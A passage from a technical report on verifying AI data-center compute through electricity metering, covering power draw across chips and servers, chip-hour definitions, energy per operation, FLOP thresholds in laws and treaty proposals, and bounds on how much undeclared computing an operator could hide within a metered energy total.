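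Servers with the same accelerators can also draw different amounts of power. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 took almost the same time on both of the 2025 servers, 2,480 seconds with air cooling and 2,466 with liquid, so the chip-hours were practically equal. The air-cooled server still used 24 percent more power. Its accelerators drew only 4 percent more, so most of the difference came from the rest of the machine. Fans are the most likely cause, although the two servers also had different processors. The power draw a verifier measures on one make of server under load may therefore differ substantially from that of another make with the same chips.

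Power per server can also vary with the number of servers a job uses. In the benchmark data that Newkirk and colleagues analyzed, the same type of fine-tuning averaged 7.73 kilowatts per server on 8 servers and 5.91 on 64. The larger run lasted less than two minutes, so starting up probably took up much of that time. A months-long training run would spend only a small share of its time starting up, but a research group running thousands of short experiments could spend a large share.

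### Serving

Serving a language model has two stages. The chip first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic and tends to draw high power. It then generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and spends much of that time fetching the model's parameters from memory, which usually takes less power. Vercellino and colleagues cite Patel and colleagues, who found these two stages in cloud data centers. Patel and colleagues also found that training servers came within about 3 percent of the available power at their collective peaks, while inference servers left about 21 percent unused.

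A busy server handles many requests together, so the two stages overlap and the monthly total depends on the server's average power. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured the energy that NVIDIA's H100 and newer B200 chips used to run 46 models. Power rose with the number of requests a chip handled at once. The power a serving chip draws while busy therefore depends on how many customers are using it, and can change between afternoon and night even if the model stays the same.

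That dependence weakens when traffic is heavy. In tests with Llama 3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, Vercellino and colleagues found that power leveled off near 2.8 kilowatts at about 25 requests per second. A verifier could therefore treat power draw while busy as roughly constant for heavily used serving chips, but would need to estimate traffic for lightly used ones.

The same group used its measurements to simulate whole sites for a year. At a simulated 10-megawatt site running training jobs, power peaked at about 7.3 megawatts, even with every server occupied. Average power was 2.38 megawatts when jobs occupied 20 percent of the servers, 3.56 at 40 percent, 4.74 at 60 percent and 5.91 at 80 percent. These values lie almost exactly on a straight line, as the chip-hour equation predicts, because the simulation gave each type of job the same power profile however full the site was, so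 they are not evidence about real sites.

### Chips that are loaded but waiting

The equation treats every chip as either busy or idle, but real chips spend a good deal of time in between. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded the power and activity of 756 accelerators at a university every second for 31 days. They looked for periods of at least five seconds in which a program was loaded on a chip but the chip's computing and memory activity stayed below 5 percent and traffic on its data links stayed below one gigabyte per second.

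A chip uses far more power when a loaded program is idle than when no program is loaded. One NVIDIA L40S drew about 110 watts while a program waited and about 35 watts after it ended. The hardware keeps its clocks running fast during the wait, presumably so that work can resume quickly. Lei and colleagues extended the wait to 2,048 seconds (34 minutes), and power still did not fall.

They could see what happened just before each wait, but they could not see inside users' programs. In 48 percent of cases the chip had been exchanging data with the rest of its server, and in 17 percent there had been heavy network traffic. Direct links between chips accounted for another 2 percent. In the remaining third, a burst of computing had ended. Training jobs spent 13 percent of their loaded time waiting, and jobs that served live requests spent 61 percent.

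Jobs of at least two hours divided their time and energy as follows.

| State of the chip | Share of allocated time | Share of energy |
|---|---|---|
| No program loaded yet | 24% | 7% |
| Program loaded, waiting | 15% | 10% |
| Active | 61% | 83% |

Dividing energy by time shows that a waiting chip drew about half as much power as an active one, and an empty chip about a fifth. The cluster mixed six models of accelerator, so these are only rough averages. Still, waiting is too different from both idling and working to count as either. A verifier can give it its own term:

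E = N·T·P<sub>idle</sub> + W·(P<sub>wait</sub> − P<sub>idle</sub>) + A·(P<sub>active</sub> − P<sub>idle</sub>)

Here W is the number of waiting chip-hours and A is the number of active ones. This refinement adds a second unknown, and the verifier cannot determine both from one energy total. The verifier would also need the operator's figure for one of them, or readings detailed enough to tell the two states apart.

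Commercial serving may involve less waiting than the university's, but the amount varies widely. Lei and colleagues replayed commercial services' request logs on L40S chips running an open model. The chips waited 76 percent of the time when replaying requests to a coding service on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and 14 percent when replaying requests to a chat service for Alibaba's Qwen models. Average power in the coding replay was 124 watts per chip. The published shares of time and energy imply roughly 200 watts for the Qwen chat replay, if chips drew the same power while waiting in both. A chip-hour of serving with the same chip and model could thus use about 60 percent more energy, depending on when customers send their requests.

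### Allocated, busy and billed chip-hours

An operator can honestly count chip-hours in several ways. A chip-hour is allocated if the scheduling software has reserved the chip for a job, whether or not the job uses it. It is busy if the chip is running work, and billed if someone pays for it.

In the university's longer jobs, a program was loaded for 76 of every 100 allocated chip-hours, and the chip was active for 61. If an operator declared all 100 and the verifier multiplied them by the power of an active chip, the expected energy would be 36 percent too high. Even though the declared hours were accurate, this error would leave room for a large amount of undeclared work.

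Billed hours are a poor measure of energy use because billing depends on contract terms. A cloud customer who reserves chips in advance generally pays for them even when they sit idle. A developer that sells access to its model usually charges by the token and may not bill anyone for its own research. Invoices can still help confirm that a customer exists and how many chips it rented.

The choice of definition can also change the answer to a policy question. Suppose an operator must devote 70 percent of its chip-hours to customers, and meets that requirement exactly by counting the hours in which a program is loaded. If serving chips were idle for 61 percent of that time and research chips for 13 percent, as serving and training jobs were at the university, customers would get only 51 percent of the active hours. If serving chips were idle for 14 percent of the time, as in the Qwen chat replay,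 customers would get almost exactly 70 percent of the active hours too.

A declaration should therefore state which hours it counts, and ideally give both allocated and busy hours. Google already collects a measure close to busy hours alongside power readings. Schneider and colleagues describe this measure, called duty cycle, as the fraction of time that a chip is in use. A rule based on duty cycle would still need to specify whether a chip counts as in use when its program is loaded but waiting.

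### Differences between identical chips

Manufacturing leaves small differences between chips of the same model. In the stress test on the 2025 air-cooled server, the slowest of the eight H100s performed 45.2 trillion operations per second and the fastest 46.8. Vercellino and colleagues found that idle H100s in the same server drew an average of 72.5 watts each, with differences of a few watts between chips. At a site with thousands of chips, random differences like these largely cancel out.

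Temperature affects many chips in the same direction, so its effect does not cancel out across them. H100s adjust their voltage and clock speed based on temperature and workload. The liquid-cooled chips in the 2025 stress test stayed between 41 and 50 °C and performed about 17 percent more operations than the air-cooled ones, which ran at 54 to 72 °C. The liquid-cooled server as a whole drew 6.99 kilowatts, compared with 8.16 for the air-cooled one.

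Sensors can also share an error. Vercellino and colleagues cite NVIDIA documentation that says the chips' power readings are accurate to plus or minus 5 percent. If all the sensors at the example site were off by 5 percent in the same direction, an estimate of busy chip-hours based on their readings would be off by about 7 percent. A few external meters on a sample of servers would reveal such a bias.

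### Power caps and clock speeds

Operators can also change how much power a chip uses. A power cap is a software setting that makes the chip slow its clocks when it would otherwise exceed a chosen wattage. An operator might use one to run more chips on a limited electricity supply. The capped job takes longer, so it needs more chip-hours, but each chip-hour uses less energy.

Suppose the operator of the example site lowered the busy draw from 0.99 to 0.85 kilowatts per chip without telling the verifier. The same metered 5.46 gigawatt-hours could then power 6.1 million busy chip-hours instead of 5.0 million. Each chip-hour would do somewhat less computation, but a verifier who relied on the old figure would miss the extra 1.1 million.

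Lowering clocks only while chips wait can save energy with little loss of total output. Lei and colleagues tried this on an L40S while replaying the Azure coding requests. Average power fell from 123.9 to 96.4 watts when they lowered the computing clock, and to 82.2 watts when they lowered the memory clock too. The chip served the same number of requests in the same period, so its chip-hours did not change. But customers would have noticed the slower responses, because the time within which 95 percent of them arrived rose from 2.31 seconds to 2.99 with the computing clock lowered and to 6.03 with both lowered.

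A busy draw is thus valid only for the settings at which it was measured, and the operator controls the telemetry that reports those settings. The verifier could instead ask the operator to run a known job on randomly chosen servers and meter them during the run, although the operator might restore normal settings for the test. Continuous rack meters would make this harder to hide, because the draw during the test should match the draw during similar declared work.

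### Published records of chip-hours and energy

Some developers have published both the chip-hours and the energy used to train a model. Often the energy figure is just the chip-hours multiplied by an assumed power, so it can't be used to test the chip-hour equation.

*Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) reports that training BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, took 1,082,990 hours on A100 accelerators and 433,196 kilowatt-hours. The energy figure is exactly the number of hours multiplied by the A100's rated power of 0.4 kilowatts, so the two figures would agree even if the number of hours were wrong.

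Meta uses the same approach for its Llama models, according to Newkirk and colleagues. For the largest of the first Llama models, with 65 billion parameters, Meta's researchers reported 1,022,362 A100 hours and 449 megawatt-hours. They calculated the energy by multiplying the hours by 0.4 kilowatts and by a PUE of 1.1. Calculations like these give a reasonable idea of a model's carbon footprint, which was their purpose, but they can't be used to check chip-hours because the energy figure is derived from the chip-hours.

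Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, measured the power draw of one server every 25 milliseconds while training its open model OLMo. It averaged the readings over the training run and multiplied by the number of servers. This is better evidence of how much power the servers draw under load than a power rating is. But the total is still proportional to the number of servers the developer says it used, so it cannot reveal servers the developer did not declare.

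Other records contain power readings from all the hardware that they cover.

| Record | Chip-hours | Energy (kWh) | kWh per chip-hour | Origin of the energy figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 176B | 1,082,990 | 433,196 | 0.40 | Hours × chip rating |
| LLaMA 65B | 1,022,362 | 449,000 | 0.44 | Hours × chip rating × PUE |
| GPT-3 175B benchmark, 64 H100 servers | About 490 | 465 | 0.96 | Server readings, with an estimate for network switches |
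| Llama 2 13B at Brookhaven, one H100 server | 64 | 62 | 0.97 | Rack power distribution units |
| Image classifier at Brookhaven, small batches | 214 | 123 | 0.58 | Rack power distribution units |
| University cluster, 756 mixed accelerators | About 562,000 installed | 74,491 | 0.13 | On-chip sensors |

In these records, H100s used between 0.58 and 0.97 kilowatt-hours per chip-hour, less than the 1.28 implied by the server's rating. The two language-model runs used nearly the same energy per chip-hour, even though one ran on a single server and the other on 64. That is encouraging for a verifier who knows that a site mainly trains large language models, but the runs lasted only eight hours and about one hour.

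Over the month, the accelerators in the university cluster used 41.6 percent of the energy they would have used running constantly at their rated power. Multiplying installed chip-hours by rated power would have given about 179,000 kilowatt-hours, more than twice the recorded amount. Lei and colleagues could explain much of the difference because their unusually complete record also showed when each chip was active, waiting or empty. However, their power readings came from the chips themselves, and they had no outside meter that would have revealed a chip missing from the list.

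## From energy to the number of operations

Laws and treaty drafts often limit AI training by the number of operations, which electricity meters don't measure. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give numerical limits. One would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, one above 10<sup>25</sup> and two above 10<sup>27</sup>. Three of the four would also license or monitor smaller runs, starting at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in the strictest proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, adds a separate limit for post-training, which includes further training of existing models.

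Two of the proposals also cap the speed of the hardware, at 10<sup>19</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. Those speeds correspond to roughly 10,000 and 100,000 NVIDIA H100 accelerators, so a verifier could check such a cap by counting chips. A cap on total compute is harder to check. The verifier must convert kilowatt-hours into chip-hours and, if the rule is in FLOP rather than chip-hours, must also know how many operations the chips performed per unit of energy.

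### Peak rate and rated power

The easiest way to estimate a chip's energy per operation is to divide its rated power by its peak number of operations per second, using the manufacturer's specifications. A watt is one joule per second, so the result is in joules per operation, usually expressed in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules.

| Accelerator | Peak 16-bit rate (trillion operations per second) | Rated power (W) | Energy per operation (pJ) | Energy for 10<sup>25</sup> operations (GWh) |
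|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | 300 | 2.40 | 6.7 |
| A100 | 312 | 400 | 1.28 | 3.6 |
| H100 | 989 | 700 | 0.71 | 2.0 |
| GB200, one accelerator | 2,500 | 1,200 | 0.48 | 1.3 |

Energy per operation fell by a factor of five over these four generations, so the verifier must at least know which chips a site has. The figures exclude the energy used by the rest of the server and by cooling.

The peak rates depend on how operations are counted. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, derive the H100's peak rate from its design: 132 processing units, each doing 4,096 operations per clock cycle, at 1.83 billion cycles per second. The basic step of matrix multiplication, multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, counts as two operations. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 2)* (2026), a paper on scientific computing, corrects an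 earlier draft that counted some of these steps as one operation but divided by peak rates in which they count as two. A declaration with the same mistake could be wrong by a factor of two.

Chips do not sustain their published peak rates, which assume the highest clock speed. A chip under full load slows its clock to stay within its power and temperature limits. When Pedersen and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, ran a large matrix multiplication continuously on an H100, the clock averaged 1.35 billion cycles per second. At that speed, even a fully busy chip would reach only 74 percent of the published peak.

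Most jobs fall far short of that. In this section, utilization means the share of the peak operation rate that a job achieves. Pedersen and colleagues examined 608 training jobs on a commercial H100 cluster, each using between 8 and 5,888 chips, and found that utilization averaged 25 percent. They describe 35 to 50 percent as the healthy range.

Chips draw less power at low utilization, but not proportionally less, so each operation takes more energy. If H100 servers draw 0.96 kilowatts per chip, as they did in the GPT-3 training benchmark, 10<sup>25</sup> operations take 5.4 gigawatt-hours at 50 percent utilization. They would take 10.8 gigawatt-hours at 25 percent utilization if the draw stayed the same. The estimate from the chip's specifications was 2.0 gigawatt-hours.

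### What determines the energy per operation

Kimpson and colleagues describe a chip's power draw with a simple model:

P(t) = r(t)·F(t) + P<sub>0</sub>(t)

Here P(t) is the power at time t, F(t) is the number of operations per second, and r(t) is the energy per operation. P<sub>0</sub>(t) is the overhead, the power the equipment would draw if it did no operations. Over a month, the total energy is the number of operations multiplied by the average energy per operation, plus the overhead energy.

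A meter shows only the total energy used, which is consistent with many operations that each use little energy or fewer that each use more. A chip that draws 300 watts above its overhead could be doing 273 trillion operations per second at 1.1 pJ each, or 136 trillion at 2.2 pJ each.

Most of the energy in an operation goes into switching. A chip represents bits as electrical charges, and changing a bit charges or discharges the tiny capacitors that its transistors and wires form. Kimpson and colleagues therefore write the energy per operation as

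r = α·(C/N)·V<sup>2</sup>

where C is the total capacitance of the circuits, α is the fraction of it that switches in a clock cycle, N is the number of operations the chip completes in that cycle, and V is the supply voltage. Clock speed does not appear. A faster clock makes the circuits switch more often, but they also complete operations more often, so the energy for each one stays the same. Clock speed matters indirectly, because faster clocks need a higher voltage.

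The number format affects both C and N. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes much more circuitry than multiplying two 8-bit numbers, and a chip can do several 8-bit operations in the time it takes to do one 32-bit operation. The A100's peak rate rises from 19.5 trillion operations per second for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 312 trillion for 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion for 8-bit integers.

This effect is large enough that a chip can save energy by doing more operations. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) tests a method that splits each 32-bit number into three 16-bit pieces and multiplies every piece of one number by every piece of the other, so nine multiplications replace one. For large matrices on a GB200, the method was about 40 percent more energy-efficient than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so each 16-bit operation must have used about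 a thirteenth of the energy of a 32-bit one.

For the same number of operations, the number of bits that change depends on the data values. A chip's input circuits hardly switch if it multiplies zeros over and over, and they switch as much as possible if every bit of each new number is the opposite of the one before.

Moving data also takes energy. Reading a number from a chip's main memory uses about a hundred times as much energy as reading it from memory next to the arithmetic circuits. In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) analyzed a large matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's B200. The chip fetched new data while still calculating with the old, so data movement caused no delay, but it still used 17.9 percent of the energy. Their redesigned software cut that share to 12.6 percent and used 5.5 percent less energy for the same multiplication.

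A power meter on this chip would have shown the same reading for both versions of the software, because both ran at the B200's limit of 1,000 watts. The more efficient version used less energy because it finished sooner. When a chip is at its power limit, its wattage doesn't indicate how much energy it uses per operation.

The energy used per operation rises with the square of the voltage. Chips run at around one volt and adjust it by roughly 10 percent in either direction as the clock speed changes, so an operation at the highest voltage would use about 1.5 times as much energy as one at the lowest. Liu and colleagues found that voltage barely changes at low clock speeds and climbs steeply near the top. An operator can therefore get more operations from each joule by slowing its chips down slightly, although the job then takes longer and uses more overhead energy.

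### Measurements on the A100

Kimpson and colleagues measured how number format, data values and data movement affect the energy per operation on one A100. In each run, they had the GPU multiply 2,048 × 2,048 matrices repeatedly for about 1.5 seconds, then divided the energy used by the number of operations. They tested 60 combinations of five number formats, six kinds of data and two ways of supplying the data.

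| What varied | Settings | Most expensive ÷ least expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | Ordinary 32-bit, a shortened 32-bit format, two 16-bit formats, 8-bit integers | 13.5 |
| Data values | Six patterns, from all zeros to alternating opposite bits | 1.88 |
| Data movement | Reusing one set of matrices from on-chip cache, or rotating through eight sets from main memory | 1.04 |
| Voltage | Not tested | About 1.5 (assumed) |

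Each measured figure is the typical effect of changing one factor while the other two stayed the same. Across all 60 combinations, energy per operation ranged from 0.786 pJ for 8-bit zeros to 19.5 pJ for ordinary 32-bit numbers with alternating bits, a factor of 25. At these extremes, one gigawatt-hour used by the chips could represent from 1.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> to 4.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The strictest proposed prohibition, at 10<sup>24</sup> operations, lies within that range.

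Most of this spread comes from the number format, and the high-energy end is not very realistic. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on an A100 runs at a sixteenth of the 16-bit peak rate, so a developer would have little reason to train a large model that way. If the verifier knows that the work used 16-bit numbers, the range narrows to between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ per operation. One gigawatt-hour would then correspond to between 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

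The low end of the energy range isn't realistic either, because multiplying zeros does no useful work. To see how much energy useful 8-bit work uses, Kimpson and colleagues ran one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, on data from real text. Excluding the energy the chip would have used anyway, each additional operation used 2.5 or 3.2 pJ, depending on the layer's configuration, compared with 0.53 pJ for 8-bit operations on zeros. Part of the difference arises because the layer also did some of its work in 16-bit arithmetic.

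Multiplying large matrices involves a lot of arithmetic for each number the chip fetches, so fetching adds relatively little to the energy used. Kimpson and colleagues expect data movement to matter substantially more in jobs that spend most of their time waiting for memory. They could not test the effect of voltage because the computing cluster did not let them control the clock.

Three more A100s gave results within 2 to 3 percent of the first, so differences between individual chips seem minor. Each generation of chips would still need its own measurements, because the formats may rank in a different order on other accelerator models. On the A100, 8-bit integers used the least energy per operation. According to *FP8 is All You Need (Part 2)*, NVIDIA's newer B300 can do only 150 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, a thirtieth of its rate for 8-bit floating-point numbers.

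### From a power record to a count

To estimate how many operations a data center performed between times t<sub>a</sub> and t<sub>b</sub>, Baker and colleagues propose multiplying the power at each moment by the chips' energy efficiency at that moment, then adding up the results:

Operations = ∫ P(t)·e(M(t)) dt, from t<sub>a</sub> to t<sub>b</sub>

Here e is the number of operations per joule, and M(t) is whatever else the verifier can measure about the hardware, which might include the chips' temperature, active hours, available cooling, wear, magnetic readings and test results from reference chips. If efficiency were constant, the integral would reduce to multiplying energy by e. For example, a gigawatt-hour at 500 billion operations per joule would be 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

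Baker and colleagues think a verifier may be able to predict efficiency with small errors for any given workload, but they caution that the verifier doesn't already know which workload ran. The verifier could assume that the operator gets as many operations as it can within its power and temperature limits, but an honest operator may have good reasons not to, such as giving customers faster responses. The weather also has some effect. Meta noticed that the speed of its Llama 3 training varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day.

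The power record might therefore give the verifier only a "menu of options", with one number of operations if the chips were training a certain model and another if they were running it. The operator would then have to show the results of one of the workloads on the menu.

Baker and colleagues point out a way to cheat this check. Suppose one server's energy use is consistent with either 100 units of workload A or 200 of workload B, while a second server's is consistent with either 200 units of A or 100 of B. The operator declares that it ran 100 units of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second. In fact it ran B on the first and A on the second, completing 200 units of each. It can show the verifier the 100 units of each that it declared and keep the other 100 of each hidden. The verifier could counter this by accepting only declarations that assign each workload to the servers that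 run it efficiently.

### Why estimates can still be accurate

An experiment on a workstation with two V100s gave much more encouraging results than the A100 measurements. The experimenter trained small language models in 88 configurations that varied in model width, model depth, text length and the number of examples processed at once. The chips' sensors recorded power twice a second. Software calculated the correct number of operations in each run from the matrix dimensions, to compare with the estimate.

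The experimenter fitted the estimator on two-thirds of the configurations and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 200 random splits. A linear formula based on power alone had a median error of 12.9 percent. Adding memory activity and traffic between the chips to the formula raised the median error to 15.1 percent. A small neural network using all these readings had a median error of 10.4 percent.

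These results don't contradict a 25-fold range in energy per operation, because the V100 experiment allowed very little of that range to occur. Every run used 16-bit numbers, which removed the largest source of variation. The jobs were all of one type, used similar data, ran on the same two chips, and kept them busy at least 80 percent of the time. The estimator had also been trained on dozens of similar jobs with known answers, which in effect gave it the energy per operation for that kind of work. Kimpson and colleagues asked what meter readings can rule out when the operator can choose the format, the data and the settings.

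Liu and colleagues also found that calibration helps. They compared several ways of predicting the energy of matrix multiplications and similar jobs on a B200. Assuming a fixed energy per operation gave an average error of 5.9 percent and a worst error of 25 percent. Their own model, which they calibrated on the same type of chip, had an average error of 0.69 percent and a worst error of 2.4 percent. However, it requires counts of the bytes moved along each path inside the chip, and these come from telemetry that the operator controls.

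A median error of 10 percent would be good enough for many rules if operators were cooperative, because the proposed limits differ from one another by factors of ten or more. But estimates for some configurations in the V100 experiment were off by more than 20 percent, and the median error rose to about 25 percent when the experimenter designed workloads to mislead the estimator. To rely on calibration, a verifier needs some assurance, which a power meter can't provide, that the jobs it has not seen resemble the ones it has seen.

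### Operations executed and operations needed

Limits on training usually refer to the operations the algorithm needs, which anyone can calculate from the model's dimensions and the amount of training data. The meter reading reflects hardware operations, which are all the operations the chip executes. In training, the two counts differ mainly because of recomputation.

Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of examples, and a backward pass, which works back through the same calculations to find how to adjust each parameter. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing all of them can take more memory than the chips have. Developers therefore often discard some of these results and calculate them again when needed. A backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass, so a step without recalculation takes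 about three times as many operations as a forward pass alone. Repeating the entire forward pass raises this to about four times, an increase of a third.

Suppose a developer declares a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but the chips execute 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> because of recomputation. The 50% increase is more than one repeated forward pass would add, but it keeps the numbers simple. A verifier who estimated 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP from the meter and ignored recomputation would conclude that an honest developer had hidden 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If the verifier always allowed for recomputation, a developer with enough memory to avoid recomputation could use the allowance for undeclared work.

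Baker and colleagues suggest multiplying the declared operations by the ratio of operations the hardware performs to operations the computation needs. The strictest choice is to assume a ratio of 1. An agreement could make this fair by forbidding recomputation, but that would make training considerably less efficient. Inference mostly avoids this problem because it has no backward pass and normally recomputes nothing.

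The chip also does extra operations because it multiplies matrices in blocks of fixed size. If a matrix doesn't divide evenly into blocks, the chip fills the remaining space with zeros and multiplies those too. Pedersen and colleagues measured this padding on H100 and GB200 chips. For matrices with at least 4,096 rows, padding increased the number of operations by 2 to 3 percent on average when the dimensions suited the hardware and by about 5 percent when they didn't. Small matrices could need over 50 percent more operations, but developers rarely use them when training large models.

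Even an honest developer may not know how many operations its algorithm needs. Pedersen and colleagues compared the utilization reported by training software with an estimate from counters on the chips. They calculated the estimate by multiplying the share of clock cycles in which the chip's matrix units are active by the clock speed as a fraction of its maximum. For one job on 288 chips, the software reported 54 percent utilization, while the counters indicated 26 percent. The software had used the wrong dimensions for part of the model, and correcting them reduced the reported figure to 18 percent. A declaration based on the original count would have been almost three times the corrected count.

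In another job, which trained a video and image model on 256 chips, the software reported 26 percent and the counters 34 percent. The developers had left out recomputation, and including it raised their figure to 33 percent. A verifier could use such counters to find honest mistakes, but they are part of the operator's telemetry, which the operator could falsify.

### Utilization in training and in token generation

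Training can use a chip's arithmetic circuits efficiently because it processes many tokens at once. The chip uses each parameter it fetches from memory for thousands of tokens before it needs the next one. Baker and colleagues call 50 percent of peak common in training, which is twice the average in the jobs that Pedersen and colleagues examined.

Token generation is very different because the chip must read the model's parameters from memory again for each new token. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and is used in two operations per token. A chip answering only one request can therefore do at most 3.35 trillion operations per second, or 0.3 percent of its peak rate. Serving 100 requests together lets it use each parameter 100 times per read, which raises the limit to 34 percent.

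Power falls much less than the operation rate. If an H100 answering a single request draws 350 watts, half its rated power, it would use about 100 pJ per operation, compared with 1.4 pJ for an H100 training at 50 percent utilization and full power. One gigawatt-hour could then supply 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations of training but only 3.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations of token generation.

Commercial services group requests together, so their figures should lie well between these two. The exact figure depends on how busy the service is and how quickly customers expect answers. To convert a serving site's energy into operations, the verifier would need to know how many requests each chip typically handled at once. An operator hiding a training run would want to understate that number, because the declared serving would then appear to need more of the site's electricity.

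## How much undeclared computing an energy total can leave unseen

Because the energy used per operation varies so much, an operator can truthfully declare some of its work and do other work without its total electricity use looking too high for what it declared. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much undeclared work a single chip could do before it used more energy than the declared work alone might have needed.

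They express the answer as a fraction, β. It is the largest number of hidden operations that the energy reading can't rule out, divided by the number the chip could perform in the same period at its peak rate in the declared number format. For an A100 declared to be doing 16-bit work, the peak rate is 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.12 × 10<sup>18</sup> in an hour. If β is 0.1, the chip could have secretly done up to a tenth of that number.

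The calculation assumes that the operator can't tamper with the meter and that the meter's random errors average out. It also assumes that the declared work ran, which the verifier must establish by other means. Baker and colleagues suggest calculating the number of operations from the declared model, data and code, or re-running parts of the program and counting the operations. The operator controls everything else that affects the reading, including the clock speed, the data values and the power the chip uses when idle.

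### Spare energy

The energy used over a period is the sum of three parts:

E = r<sub>dec</sub>·C<sub>dec</sub> + r<sub>hid</sub>·C<sub>hid</sub> + E<sub>0</sub>

C<sub>dec</sub> and C<sub>hid</sub> are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r<sub>dec</sub> and r<sub>hid</sub> are the average energy per operation of each kind, and E<sub>0</sub> is the overhead energy. The verifier knows only E and C<sub>dec</sub>.

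An honest operator might have run the declared work in the most energy-hungry way possible, using r<sub>max</sub> per operation and the highest plausible overhead. The verifier can't object to any reading up to that level. A dishonest operator could run the same work as cheaply as possible, at r<sub>min</sub> per operation and with the lowest overhead, and spend the difference on hidden work. If a hidden operation takes at least r<sub>h</sub>, then

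C<sub>hid</sub> ≤ [(r<sub>max</sub> − r<sub>min</sub>)·C<sub>dec</sub> + ΔP<sub>0</sub>·T] ÷ r<sub>h</sub>

Here ΔP<sub>0</sub> is the gap between the highest and lowest overhead power, and T is the length of the period. Dividing both sides by the chip's capacity, F·T, where F is its peak rate in the declared format, gives

β ≤ s·h + b, where s = (r<sub>max</sub> − r<sub>min</sub>) ÷ r<sub>h</sub> and b = ΔP<sub>0</sub> ÷ (r<sub>h</sub>·F)

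The declared utilization, h, is declared operations as a share of capacity. An operator can hide s operations for each one it declares, and uncertainty about the overhead lets it hide a further amount, b, even if it declares no work.

### Spare machine time

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a fraction h of the period, even at the peak rate, so at most 1 − h is left. The hidden work may use a number format that runs faster than the declared one. If γ is the ratio of the two peak rates, the hidden work can't exceed (1 − h)γ. It has to satisfy both limits, so

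β(h) = min[s·h + b, (1 − h)γ]

As declared work increases, the operator has more spare energy for undeclared work but less chip time to do it in. When h is 1, declared work takes up all of the chip's time, so β is zero however uncertain the energy figures are. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) uses the same principle without a power meter. Its verifier re-checks enough recorded work to show that the operator could not have had the time or free chips to do anything else.

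The worst case for the verifier is the point where the two limits are equal:

h = (γ − b) ÷ (s + γ), β = γ(s + b) ÷ (s + γ)

### The result for an A100

The range for the declared work comes from the 16-bit tests described earlier, in which an operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ. Using this range assumes that the verifier has confirmed the declared format.

To measure the overhead, Kimpson and colleagues recorded the chip's power in five idle states. The lowest reading was 62.9 watts, on a cold chip before any program had started, and the highest was 96.2 watts, just after heavy work. Allowing for a 5 percent sensor error at each end gives a gap of 41.2 watts.

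The hidden work was 8-bit multiplication by zeros, which was added in increasing amounts to a fixed 16-bit job. Each extra operation added about 0.53 pJ, and the analysis used the lower confidence limit, 0.51 pJ. Dividing total energy by total operations gives a higher figure, 0.786 pJ, because it includes power the chip would have drawn anyway.

With the A100's peak rates for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, the result is

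- s = (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 = 2.14
- b = 41.2 W ÷ (0.51 pJ × 312 × 10<sup>12</sup> per second) = 0.26
- γ = 624 ÷ 312 = 2
- h = (2 − 0.26) ÷ (2.14 + 2) = 0.42
- β = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) ÷ (2.14 + 2) = 1.16

A value above one means that the chip could hide more operations than its capacity. This is possible because capacity is measured in 16-bit operations, while the hidden operations are 8-bit and run twice as fast. In one hour, the declared work would take about 25 minutes at the peak rate. In the remaining 35 minutes, the chip could do 1.30 × 10<sup>18</sup> 8-bit operations, which is 1.16 times its 16-bit capacity for the whole hour. The spare energy, 143 watt-hours from the declared work and 41 from the overhead, would be just enough.

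The limits change with the declared utilization as follows.

| Declared utilization, h | Limit from energy | Limit from time | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.60 | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.00 | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary training falls close to the worst case. The range that Pedersen and colleagues consider healthy, 35 to 50 percent of the peak rate, corresponds to a β between 1.0 and 1.16. A training job at 50 percent may keep its chips occupied all month, but the formula counts half of their time as free because the verifier can't tell from an energy total how fast the job ran.

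Metering for longer doesn't help much. Random meter errors shrink as a share of the total, but the spare energy grows in proportion to the declared work and the length of the period.

### How realistic the worst case is

The formula simultaneously sets the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work to the values most favorable to the operator. Nobody has shown that one real workload can reach all three. Test runs on an A100 showed that β can reach at least 0.41. The declared work in those runs used about 22 percent of capacity, a level at which the formula gives a β of 0.72. For a verifier who has a meter and has confirmed the declared format, the true worst case therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

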